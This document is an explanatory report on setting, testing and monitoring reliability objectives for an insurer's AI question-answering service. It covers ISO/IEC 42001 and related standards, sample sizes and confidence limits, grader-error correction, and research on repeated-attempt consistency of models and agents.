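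The third case is a silent update. The insurer's error rate is 0.6% in May, the supplier replaces the model in June without notice, and the error rate in July is 2.1%. ISO/IEC's outline contains a similar example, in which a system uses the latest version of a commercial language model and a change to the model stops it producing output in the required form. The outline classes this as a quality or adaptability issue in the model but a reliability issue in the system that depends on it. By that reasoning, the supplier may truthfully report that the new model does better on the supplier's own tests even though the insurer's service has become less reliable.

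The supplier might answer that reliability only applies under given conditions, and that the model version was one of them. That is fair if the insurer's contract fixes the version. If the contract lets the supplier update at will, updates are among the normal conditions of use, and the insurer's objective has to hold through them. The outline notes that updates are fairly frequent, irregular and made without users' knowledge, but that users can still measure how often an update breaks their system.

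An update can also change behaviour without adding errors. If the new model started sending a third of all questions to human advisers, every answer it gave could still be correct, but the service would no longer behave as the insurer intended.

Rare policies are the hardest case, because the overall figure can look good. Suppose that 19,800 of the month's questions concern common policies and 200 concern houseboats:

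| Questions about | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common policies | 19,800 | 99 | 0.5% |
| Houseboat policies | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All policies | 20,000 | 159 | 0.8% |

The insurer meets its 1% objective, but houseboat owners get a wrong answer almost one time in three. ISO/IEC's draft of TR 42106 describes the same problem in driverless cars. Developers often score object detection by its average precision across classes, but missing a pedestrian at risk matters far more than missing a street sign. The average can make the system look more suitable than it is, because the less important classes are more likely to appear in the data.

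Whether this system is reliable depends on the definition used. Under ISO/IEC 25059 it has a reliability problem, because robustness is part of reliability and the system does not stay correct in unusual circumstances. ISO/IEC 22989 is less clear, since its definition does not specify whether results must be consistent over time, across types of question or both. The proposal for measuring reliability ties it to an operational profile, which is the mix of inputs a system receives in real use, with their frequencies. Houseboat questions make up 1% of this mix, so the system is reliable for the insurer's customers as a whole but unreliable for houseboat owners. The insurer should either set a separate limit for rare policies or send those questions to an adviser.

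### Where ISO/IEC 42001 mentions reliability

Reliability appears in the guidance for control A.9.3, on objectives for responsible use, but not in the control itself. The guidance, B.9.3, suggests nine objectives: fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, reliability, safety, robustness and redundancy, privacy and security, and accessibility. Reliability, safety and robustness are separate items, as they would be under ISO/IEC 22989. The guidance on verification and validation, B.6.2.4, also mentions reliability requirements, including acceptable error rates, as a possible basis for an evaluation plan.

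Annex C's own list of eleven possible objectives includes robustness and safety but does not list reliability separately. This has little formal effect because Annex C is only informative, but a company that uses it as a checklist could overlook reliability. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, does include reliability among its sources of risk, according to ISO/IEC's proposal.

Because the organisation chooses the objective, it also chooses what reliability means and what level is required. A supplier could define reliability as the service being available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. This objective is measurable and consistent with ISO/IEC 25059, which treats availability as part of reliability. The supplier could meet it every month even if 5% of its answers were wrong. An auditor could correctly confirm that the supplier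 set, monitored and met its reliability objective without giving the insurer any information about errors in the answers.

The insurer can do better in its own objective. For example:

- In each calendar month, at most 1% of answers misstate the cover in force on the day of the question.
- For any single type of policy, the limit is 3%.
- When the same question about the same policy comes up again, the decision on cover changes in at most 0.5% of cases.
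- All three limits continue to apply after the supplier changes the model.

These figures are illustrative. They let a policyholder, regulator or auditor tell what the insurer means by reliability and whether the insurer has achieved it.

### The shortage of reliability metrics

SC 42 has noted that reliability is measured too little. The 2024 committee draft of ISO/IEC TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, says that existing metrics "heavily prioritize measurement of functional suitability", to the exclusion of reliability, maintainability, usability and security. The final draft of December 2025 puts this more mildly, saying that existing metrics are "mainly relevant" to functional suitability and that measures of the other characteristics "appear not to be addressed". ISO/IEC published the finished report on 20 July 2026.

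The drafts' list of common metrics supports the remark. It includes accuracy, precision and recall for classification, and a score based on the overlap of word sequences for summarisation. All of these compare outputs with expected outputs. A supplier could report them all from a single test run without asking any question twice, so the scores would not distinguish system A from system B.

The 2024 committee draft named ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a management-system standard, stated that such standards "cannot by themselves produce trustworthy products", and called for technical standards on development, testing and benchmarking to supplement them. The final draft's section on management frameworks omits the quoted sentence, but the deletion may be purely editorial, since the section was shortened considerably. The idea also appears in CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 25059, which describes trustworthiness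 both as an organisational process, guided by standards like ISO/IEC 42001, and as a set of requirements for the system's own properties.

ISO/IEC TS 25058 gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the quality model. ISO/IEC (2024) published it in January 2024 and has since marked it for revision. TS 25570, the specification on reliability, was still a working draft in May 2026. For now, an insurer that wants to measure reliability in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989 has to decide for itself what counts as a failure and repeat its measurements often enough to see whether the answers stay consistent.

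## How reliability objectives are meant to be verified, validated and monitored

Once the insurer has written down its 1% limit, it needs evidence that the answering service meets that limit, both before launch and for as long as policyholders use the service. In ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.4 covers testing, A.6.2.6 covers operation, A.6.2.8 covers event logs, and clause 9.1 covers measurement in general. None of them specifies an error rate or a number of test questions, so the insurer has to set both.

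### Verification, validation and objective evidence

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), also known as TS 42119-2, defines verification as checking a system against its specified requirements and validation as checking it against the requirements for a particular use. Both depend on objective evidence.

The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". A set of 1,000 graded answers, kept together with the questions and the policy texts, meets this definition, but a supplier's assurance that its model is highly accurate does not. If a manager tries a dozen questions and likes the replies, her opinion is not objective evidence either. The dozen answers would be objective evidence if she kept them, though very little of it.

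Suppose the specification requires every answer to match the current standard policy wording and to arrive within ten seconds. The supplier tests the system on 1,000 questions and it meets both requirements, so it passes verification. However, a fifth of the insurer's household customers have bought optional extras, such as accidental damage cover, and the specification does not mention extras. A customer with accidental damage cover asks about red wine spilled on a carpet, and the system tells her that her policy excludes it. The answer matches the standard wording but is wrong for her, so the system fails validation, at least for customers with extras.

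A system can also fail verification and pass validation. If the specification requires a clause number in every answer and the system omits it from 4% of answers, it fails verification. But the system may still be fit for answering policyholders if the insurer wanted the clause numbers only for its own staff and the answers state the cover correctly.

Machine learning uses the word "validation" in another sense, which can mislead a buyer. In TS 42119-2, "validation data" are used to compare candidate models during development, and separate "test data" are used to assess the final model. Good results on a supplier's validation data therefore do not confirm that the chosen model suits the insurer's policyholders.

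### Testing and release under A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5

Control A.6.2.4 requires documented verification and validation measures, as well as criteria for using them. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4* paraphrases the criteria requirement as a duty to specify standards for "how and when" the organisation carries out the measures. On this reading, a rule such as "test before every new model version" could meet the requirement without setting any result that the system must achieve. Slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001* similarly state that all the life cycle controls place requirements on the process "but leave many details undefined".

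The guidance in B.6.2.4 is more specific. The measures can include test methods and tools, the selection of test data and how well the data represent the intended domain of use, and release criteria. The guidance also recommends an evaluation plan and gives acceptable error rates as an example of what the plan can include. This example is the closest the standard comes to the insurer's 1%.

**Test methods.** The insurer has to look elsewhere for actual methods. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), or TS 25058, lists several that would suit it:

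- An expert panel reviews the test results, which makes sense when a system replaces expert judgement. The insurer could use experienced claims staff.
- A benchmark compares the system with whatever it replaces, such as the error rate of human advisers.
- A field trial tests the system in real conditions, perhaps with a few hundred policyholders and an adviser checking each answer.
- Metamorphic testing checks relationships between inputs and outputs. If the insurer asks the same question in two wordings, the decision on cover should be the same.

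Metamorphic testing helps with the test oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing what the right output is. The AI Standards Hub describes this as the main challenge in TR 29119-11, an earlier ISO/IEC report on testing AI-based systems. The insurer has less of this problem than many deployers because its policy wordings settle most questions, but two claims handlers may still disagree about whether a slow leak counts as a burst pipe. Asking the system the same question in two different wordings can expose a contradiction before anyone has decided which answer is right, but it will miss an error if the system gives the same wrong answer both times.

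ISO/IEC TS 25058 recommends that test data represent the actual operating conditions and differ from the data used to build the model. The insurer's best source is probably a record of policyholders' real questions. Questions written by staff tend to be tidier, and staff know which policy they are asking about. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about ten on houseboats, so the insurer would need to add more if it wants a separate result for them.

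According to AvISO's *Quality of data for AI systems*, control A.7.4 requires an organisation to document its data quality requirements and ensure that the data used "to develop and operate" the system meet them. The stored policy wordings are data used to operate the service, so if the insurer had required them to be up to date, the outdated travel policy in March would be a data quality failure as well as a source of wrong answers.

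Guidance from other bodies is firmer about who has to test. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* tells British police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own force's data. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equally direct rule for deployers that buy a finished model.

Control A.6.2.5 requires the organisation to document a deployment plan and ensure that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. This comes closer to setting a minimum standard than A.6.2.4 does, although the organisation decides what is appropriate. According to the consultancy Thamer James, the guidance advises organisations to document release criteria, record verification and validation results, and meet performance metrics before release.

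Release criteria often conflict. The insurer could reduce wrong answers by sending more questions to human advisers, but policyholders would then wait longer. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, which cites A.6.2.4 and A.9.3 as related, advises customers to reconsider their thresholds in such cases and document the reasons. This is sensible during planning but risky after a test, because a company that may change its threshold after seeing the result can release almost anything and still have complete documentation. The insurer should set and date its criterion before the test begins.

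Readers can mistake the numbers in templates for requirements of the standard. InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) suggests acceptance criteria such as an AUC of at least 0.82 and a disparity between groups of at most 10%. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. It suits a model that scores claims for fraud but is of little use for one that writes answers. The template invites users to tailor the criteria, and the insurer would have to replace the AUC criterion.

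### Monitoring and event logs

Conditions in real use can differ from those in testing, and they can change over time. According to Thamer James's summary, the guidance on control A.6.2.6 includes checking for errors and failures, checking that the system still performs as designed, and recording and testing repairs. It also covers drift. TS 42119-2 defines concept drift as a change in the statistical properties of the input data that worsens performance.

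The insurer could see this in a cold January. Suppose the system gets 4% of burst-pipe questions wrong and 0.6% of all others. If 5% of questions are normally about burst pipes, the overall error rate is 0.77%. If a freeze raises that share to 25%, the error rate rises to 1.45%, above the limit, although neither the model nor the policy wording has changed.

Readers should check paraphrases of this control against the standard. For example, AvISO's *AI system operation and monitoring* uses "should" even in its first sentence, where Annex A uses "shall".

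TS 42119-2 recommends repeating the initial model tests periodically in production. The insurer could rerun its 1,000 release questions every month, which would be a good way to notice that the supplier had replaced the model. A fixed set of questions cannot detect a change in what policyholders ask, so the insurer also has to grade a fresh sample of live answers. This takes more staff time because nobody has prepared the correct answers in advance. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, performance consistency and drift are an open challenge when organisations retrain models or change the underlying technology, and there are no widely adopted standards for dealing with them.

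A live sample depends on event logs, which A.6.2.8 covers. According to the guidance, logs can record when someone used the system, the production data it worked on and any outputs outside its intended range of operation. A confident, well-written answer that misstates the cover looks much like a correct one, so software is unlikely to flag it as out of range. The insurer therefore has to log ordinary answers too, with the question, the model version and the version of the policy text.

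*AI monitoring, drift detection & logs*, a guide from the vendor Sprinto, describes audit-ready logs as showing "what happened, when, and who responded". Such an incident log would help the insurer explain the errors it already knows about, but calculating an error rate also requires a count of all the answers, including those nobody complained about. The guide also states that monitoring must extend to model performance and real-world outcomes, which is good advice, although the wording of A.6.2.6 is softer.

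Clause 9.1 requires an organisation to decide what to measure, how and when, whichever controls it adopts. The methods it chooses must ensure valid results, and it must also decide when to analyse and evaluate those results. Tech Jacks Solutions, another vendor, notes that the requirement is mandatory but the organisation chooses the frequency.

The demand for valid results matters because, with a limit as low as 1%, graders' own mistakes can be as large as the error rate they are measuring. Suppose the true error rate is 0.8%. If a grader wrongly marks one correct answer in a hundred as an error, the insurer would measure about 1.8% and think it had missed its objective. A grader who instead overlooks half the real errors would report 0.4%. The insurer should therefore have a second person check at least the answers marked wrong and some of those marked right. The standard does not prescribe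 this, but an insurer that never checks its graders would struggle to explain why its method gives valid results.

### From objective to corrective action

Suppose the insurer returns to the old model after the bad result in July and agrees with the supplier that every new version must pass a test before use. The table shows the full sequence.

| Link | The insurer's version | What ISO/IEC 42001 requires | What it leaves open |
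|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | At most 1% wrong answers a month | Clause 6.2 requires AI objectives, measurable if practicable | Subject, metric and threshold |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 4 wrong answers to 1,000 test questions | A.6.2.5, if adopted, requires the system to meet "appropriate requirements"; an error rate is only an example in the guidance | Whether there is an error threshold, and its level |
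| Test | Claims staff grade answers to real past questions | A.6.2.4, if adopted, requires documented measures | Method, test data, sample size and who tests |
| Record | Questions, answers, grades, model version and date | Clause 8.1 requires enough records to give confidence that processes ran as planned | Level of detail |
| Release decision | The head of customer service approves the version in writing | A.6.2.5, if adopted, requires a deployment plan | Who decides, and whether exceptions are possible |
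| Monitoring | Staff grade 500 live answers a month | Clauses 6.2 and 9.1 require monitoring and evidence of results | Metric, method, frequency and sample size |
| Corrective action | Staff find the cause, remove it and check again | Clause 10.2 requires a response to every nonconformity | Whether a missed objective counts as one, and how far to search |

The acceptance criterion is stricter than the objective because a system can do well in a sample by luck. How much stricter it should be depends on the sample size.

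In September the supplier offers a new version. The claims staff find 3 wrong answers in 1,000, and the head of customer service releases the version. Of the 500 answers sampled in October, 4 are wrong (0.8%). In November the number rises to 8 (1.6%), and 6 of those concern optional extras. The insurer had just begun to sell extras to more customers, and the test questions had hardly covered them. Staff add the terms of the extras to the stored policy texts, look for other customers who received wrong answers, and grade a new sample in December. They also add 100 questions about extras to the release test so that the next version isn't tested with the same gap.

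In this example, the insurer made every decision in the right-hand column of the table. Another insurer could test 20 questions, allow two errors and ask the supplier's sales engineer to do the grading. An auditor might question whether this suits the risk, but the standard sets no numerical limit that it would violate.

The tester's independence is perhaps the easiest choice to overlook. Clause 9.2 covers the impartiality of internal auditors, who examine the management system, but not that of the people who test the AI. *Statement 26* of the Australian government's standard for its own agencies requires them to give testers and developers a degree of independence from each other, use different data for formal testing and development, and define pass and fail criteria. A companion page, *Evaluate*, limits formal testing to a fixed version of the system, and the results decide whether the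 agency deploys it. InfoGovANZ recommends independent testing for systems with elevated risk. The insurer's claims staff did not configure the service, so they are more independent than the supplier, though they may still feel pressure from a manager who wants the new version released quickly.

### Two meanings of "performance"

In ISO/IEC 42001, "performance" can refer to the AI or to the management system. According to the third note to definition 3.11, the meaning "is clear from the context of its use", but it is not especially clear in clause 9.1. The clause ends by requiring the organisation to evaluate the performance and effectiveness of its AI management system, while its opening words, on what the organisation needs to monitor and measure, do not specify which is meant.

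Vendors' guides disagree about what the clause covers. Micah's *AIMS Monitoring and Measurement Plan Template*, written for the compliance company Strike Graph, and Cyberday's *9.1* apply it to the performance and effectiveness of the management system. ISMS.online's *Requirement 9 Performance Evaluation* applies it to the performance of the organisation's AI systems. Scrut suggests indicators such as "audit completion rates, incident response times, or training compliance", but lists operational metrics from deployed AI systems among the possible methods.

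An insurer that asks its supplier for performance data could therefore receive a dashboard like this one:

| Indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned reviews completed | 12 of 12 |
| Staff who finished AI training | 100% |
| Incidents answered within five days | 97% |
| Model changes approved before release | 4 of 4 |

Every figure on the dashboard is a measurable result and could be true, but all of them are compatible with an error rate of 0.2%, 2% or 20%. The insurer therefore cannot use the dashboard to find out how often answers are wrong. It is useful for judging whether the supplier follows its own procedures, which matters when something goes wrong.

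The insurer can press the point by citing ISO/IEC's definition of effectiveness, which is the extent to which the organisation carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. The dashboard covers the activities. If the supplier has an objective for wrong answers, the planned result is a low error rate, and the supplier cannot evaluate effectiveness without measuring that rate. If it has no such objective, the dashboard may be all that clause 9.1 requires. The insurer should therefore ask for the objectives before the dashboard.

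A similar problem arises with individual controls, which, as the standard notes, may not have their intended effect. For example, the insurer has a rule that disputed claims go to a human adviser. In one month policyholders ask 400 questions about disputed claims. The system recognises 250 of them and sends those to an adviser, but answers the other 150 itself. The dashboard still shows 100% compliance, because it counts only the disputes that the system recognised. Clause 8.1 requires the insurer to monitor the effectiveness of its controls, so it has to search the system's ordinary answers for disputes that the system missed.

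### What the testing standards add

Several other ISO/IEC documents give more guidance on testing than ISO/IEC 42001 does. An organisation can conform to 42001 without using any of them, because the standard's only normative reference is the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Published November 2025 |
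| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation by formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Final draft sent back to committee in October 2025; further final draft in 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures | In development when part 2 appeared |
| TS 42119-8 | Assessing generative systems that turn text prompts into text | In development when part 2 appeared |
| TS 4213 | Measuring the performance of classification models | Published 2022; SC 42 has since worked on a full standard, ISO/IEC 4213, to replace it |
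| 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Part 1 published 2021, part 2 published 2023, part 3 in draft |
| TS 25058 | Evaluating AI systems against the ISO/IEC quality model | Published January 2024; marked for revision February 2026 |

None of the published documents sets an acceptable rate of wrong answers. TS 25058 says it gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary with the nature of each system. This is reasonable, since a 1% error rate might be acceptable for questions about excesses but intolerable for drug doses. A supplier can therefore truthfully state that it tested its model "in accordance with" one of these documents without giving the insurer a result.

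TS 42119-2 is the most useful document for organising the work. It starts from risks, ranks them by likelihood and consequence, and then selects tests to treat them. The insurer would rank misstated cover high, and might test the model on its own, then the complete service with its stored policy texts, and finally whether the service is acceptable to policyholders. Anyone who claims to follow the document must meet its requirements on test processes and records, which come from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series. The document also allows for risks that are better treated by something other than testing. For example, the insurer might decide that no affordable test would make the system safe for houseboat questions and send them all to an adviser.

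The draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), covers methods that complement testing and does not specify a single approach for all AI systems. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. They suit a property such as the draft's example, "a slightly darker photograph of a dog is still classified as a dog". A property such as "this answer states the cover correctly" is much harder to express mathematically, so the insurer will get more from the draft's annex on benchmarking than from its long section on proofs. ISO/IEC sent this draft back to committee and then issued a further final draft, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026).

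The older documents fit the insurer less well. TS 4213 is about models that sort inputs into classes. The insurer could use its measures by reducing each answer to "covered" or "not covered", which would show separately how often the system wrongly denies cover and how often it wrongly promises it. The 24029 series would help with misspelt or reworded questions. Part 8 of the 42119 series is the closest match for a language model that answers questions. The AIQI Consortium also mentions two work items, ISO/IEC 23281 and 23282, which are meant to cover domain-specific metrics, including the detection of hallucinations.

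### "Demonstrated to be valid and reliable"

The voluntary US AI Risk Management Framework addresses reliability more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Its outcome Measure 2.5 calls on an organisation to show that a system it plans to deploy is "valid and reliable", and to document the limits on how far the results generalise. A NIST crosswalk matches each outcome in the framework with related parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

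| NIST outcome | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.5: the system is demonstrated to be valid and reliable | B.6.2.4 verification and validation; B.6.2.5 deployment; B.6.2.7 technical documentation; B.8.2 information for users |
| Measure 1.3: people other than front-line developers take part in assessments | 6.1.2 risk assessment; 9.2.2 internal audit programme; three parts of B.5 on impact assessment |
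| Measure 2.3: performance is measured in conditions similar to deployment | B.7.4 data quality; B.6.2.6 operation and monitoring |
| Measure 4.2: experts help to validate that the system performs consistently as intended | 9.1 monitoring and measurement; 9.2.1 internal audit; B.8.2 information for users; B.8.3 external reporting |

All four matches for Measure 2.5 are in Annex B, so they are guidance. They are also about activities and documents, while the NIST outcome is about the system. An insurer could follow all four closely, test its service well, find that 5% of answers are wrong and record the result accurately, yet still not have demonstrated that the service is reliable enough for its purpose.

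The contrast has limits. A crosswalk identifies related text, which need not be equivalent. NIST does not set an error rate either, so an organisation that tolerates 5% errors could consider its system reliable under both documents. But it would at least have to claim that the system itself is reliable, and a buyer could then ask for the test behind that claim.

The match for Measure 1.3 places independent assessment under risk assessment, impact assessment and internal audit rather than under verification and validation. Measure 4.2 comes close to the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of reliability, and its matches include clause 9.1. That clause is a binding requirement, but it does not specify that measurement must begin before launch.

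## How much testing supports a reliability claim

A test on a sample of questions can support the insurer's claim that at most 1% of answers are wrong, if the sample is large enough. An unreliable system can pass a small test by luck. A system that gets 5% of its answers wrong will answer 50 questions without an error about one time in thirteen. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the acceptance criterion to the organisation, so the insurer has to work out how many questions to ask and how many errors to allow.

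### From a sample to an upper limit

A test with no errors is the easiest result to interpret. If the true error rate is p, each answer has a 1 − p chance of being right, and the chance that all n answers in a test are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses the same calculation for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

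If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of 299 right answers in a row is 0.99 to the power of 299, or 4.95%. With 298 questions, the chance is still just above 5%. An insurer that sees no errors in 299 questions can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 questions without an error. Dividing 3 by the claimed maximum error rate gives the approximate number of questions needed.

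"95% confidence" describes the test rather than the particular system, and means that a system with an error rate at or above the limit would pass no more than one time in twenty.

When the test does turn up errors, the insurer can calculate an upper limit, which is the error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. Suppose staff find 3 errors in 500 answers. The observed rate is 0.6%, but a system with a true rate of about 1.5% would make three or fewer errors in 5% of such tests. The upper limit is therefore about 1.5%, so the test neither supports nor refutes the 1% claim.

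| Questions | Errors | Observed error rate | One-sided 95% upper limit | Supports "at most 1%"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | Yes |
| 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% | No |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% | No |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 0.97% | Yes |

The fourth row is the insurer's release criterion of at most 4 errors in 1,000 questions. Five errors would push the upper limit to about 1.05%, above the 1% the insurer tolerates. The criterion protects policyholders well, but it is hard on the supplier, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about 44% of the time. If the insurer tests 2,000 questions and allows 12 errors, the same system passes about 79% of the time, and the protection against bad systems is no weaker.

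The monthly sample of 500 live answers is too small to prove the claim in most months. It supports "at most 1%" only if it contains no more than one error, and a system with a true error rate of 0.6% would produce such a sample in about one month out of five. The sample is more useful for detecting problems, although it can give false alarms. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a result at least as bad as November's 8 errors would occur about 13% of the time, so the concentration of those errors in optional extras was stronger evidence of a problem than their number.

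An insurer can't calculate a limit from "99.4% accurate" unless the supplier also reports the number of questions. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose that every score carry a confidence interval. They recommend the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test results and measures how much the score varies between them. This method fails for a perfect score, because every new sample is also perfect and the interval has zero width. For a test without errors, the insurer should use the calculation above instead.

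### What the calculation takes for granted

The test questions have to come from the operational profile, the mix of questions that policyholders actually ask. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that test cases for any software must be statistically representative of operational use, because reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A supplier's result on questions from another insurer's customers is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the system will be for this insurer's customers, however many questions the supplier used.

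Adding extra questions on rare policies, as the insurer does for houseboats, makes the sample unrepresentative. The insurer can correct for this by calculating the error rates for houseboats and other policies separately and weighting them by their real shares of questions, 1% and 99%. To support the separate 3% limit for a single type of policy, the insurer also needs a separate sample of 99 houseboat questions answered without an error, about half of those it receives in a month.

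The questions also have to be independent of each other. Suppose the insurer asks 30 questions ten times each and gets 300 right answers. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, the insurer has tested only 30 questions, and the upper limit is 9.5%, which is too high to support the 1% claim.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty of an average score when a system attempts each of M questions N times:

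variance of the average = v ÷ M + q ÷ (N × M)

Here v is the variation in the true success rate between questions, and q is the average variation between attempts at the same question. Adding attempts shrinks only the second part, while adding questions shrinks both. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

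Drawing questions at random from the month's log keeps the sampled results independent even when errors come in clumps, as they did when the travel policy changed. The results would not be independent if the sample were every question from a single afternoon, because a burst of questions about one storm could dominate it.

The system has to stay the same throughout the test, since the formula uses a single error rate for every answer. The insurer also has to count every test it runs. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one test of 299 questions, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests the supplier ran before the one in its report. For the same reason, the insurer cannot correct the three errors it found in 500 questions and then count the test as error-free, so it needs a fresh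 sample.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculation also assumes that staff or software can tell right answers from wrong ones. Many companies now use a second language model as the grader because it costs much less than people. Suppose the insurer's automated grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of right ones. In a month with 20,000 answers and a true error rate of 1%, the grader would produce the following results.

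| | Answers | Flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 200 | 160 |
| Really right | 19,800 | 396 |
| Total | 20,000 | 556 |

The grader reports an error rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate, even though it misses a fifth of the errors. About seven in ten of the answers it flags are actually correct. When errors are rare, even a small false-flag rate applies to so many correct answers that the false flags can outnumber the real errors. If the system made no errors, the grader would still report a rate of 2%.

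Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for a similar problem, estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form the insurer needs:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The numerator removes the false alarms the grader would raise even if every answer were right. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for the errors the grader misses. For the insurer, this gives (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 1%. If the catch rate is not much higher than the false-flag rate, the denominator is close to zero and the result becomes unstable.

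The insurer has to estimate both rates by having people grade some of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both this human-graded set and the test itself. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human-graded answers give an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare two mediocre systems, but it is too wide for the insurer, which is trying to measure a rate of 1%.

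The corrected error rate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the insurer uses 2% in the formula but the real false-flag rate is 2.5%, the corrected error rate is 1.6% instead of 1%. If the real false-flag rate is 1.5%, the corrected error rate is 0.4%. People would have to grade about 3,000 right answers to estimate the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point. With that many human grades, the insurer might as well count the errors directly. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate from this grader has about three and a half times the variance of a simple count of errors in the same human-graded sample, even if the software has graded an unlimited number of other answers.

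Better graders exist, but it takes a lot of data to show that one is good enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether two review comments made a similar point. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-match rate of 3.2% with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%. The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, noting that this assumes the grader is equally accurate on all of them. An insurer would make the same assumption if it calibrated its grader on questions about household policies and then used it on travel claims.

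For a limit as low as 1%, people should grade the random sample that measures the error rate. The automated grader is still useful for finding errors. If staff check the 556 answers it flagged, they will find 160 wrong ones, while a manual sample of 500 would be expected to contain only five wrong answers. Staff can then write to the policyholders concerned.

A grader can also follow a faulty answer key. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports significantly higher accuracy on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. An insurer would have the same problem if its grader checked answers against last year's policy wording.

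### Success on repeated attempts

Researchers measure consistency over repeated attempts with pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If a system succeeds 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

In practice the attempts are seldom independent, because some questions are harder for the system than others. Three systems can all be right 95% of the time on average and have very different results over eight attempts:

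| How the errors fall | Eight right in a row |
|---|---|
| Every question has a 95% chance of a right answer | 66% |
| Half the questions are always right, half are right 90% of the time | 72% |
| 95% of questions are always right, 5% are always wrong | 95% |

As long as attempts at any one question do not influence each other, the calculation for independent attempts gives the lowest pass^k that an average of 95% allows. The actual figure can be higher, so the insurer cannot work out pass^k from the average alone. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, it has to calculate pass^k for each question and then average the results. Pass^k is different from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a policyholder usually asks once and acts on the answer.

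The system in the third row of the table gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, but it always gets one question in twenty wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patients' records, separates cases in which every attempt reaches the right verdict from those in which every attempt reaches the same wrong one. The same separation would be useful to the insurer, because errors that recur every time probably have a cause that staff can find, such as a missing policy text.

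Under the insurer's own consistency limit, the decision on cover may change in at most 0.5% of repeated questions. To support a claim that the limit is met, the insurer would have to ask 598 different questions twice each and get the same decision both times for every question. It can do this before anyone grades the answers, since it only needs to check whether the two decisions match.

### Research on the reliability of models and agents

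In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to report reliability separately from average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. From the results they calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

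Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions, which is a concern for an insurer whose policyholders phrase the same request differently. Results varied between attempts even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever possible.

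Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The consistency measure may also partly explain the result, because it scores a model that fails a task every time as fully consistent.

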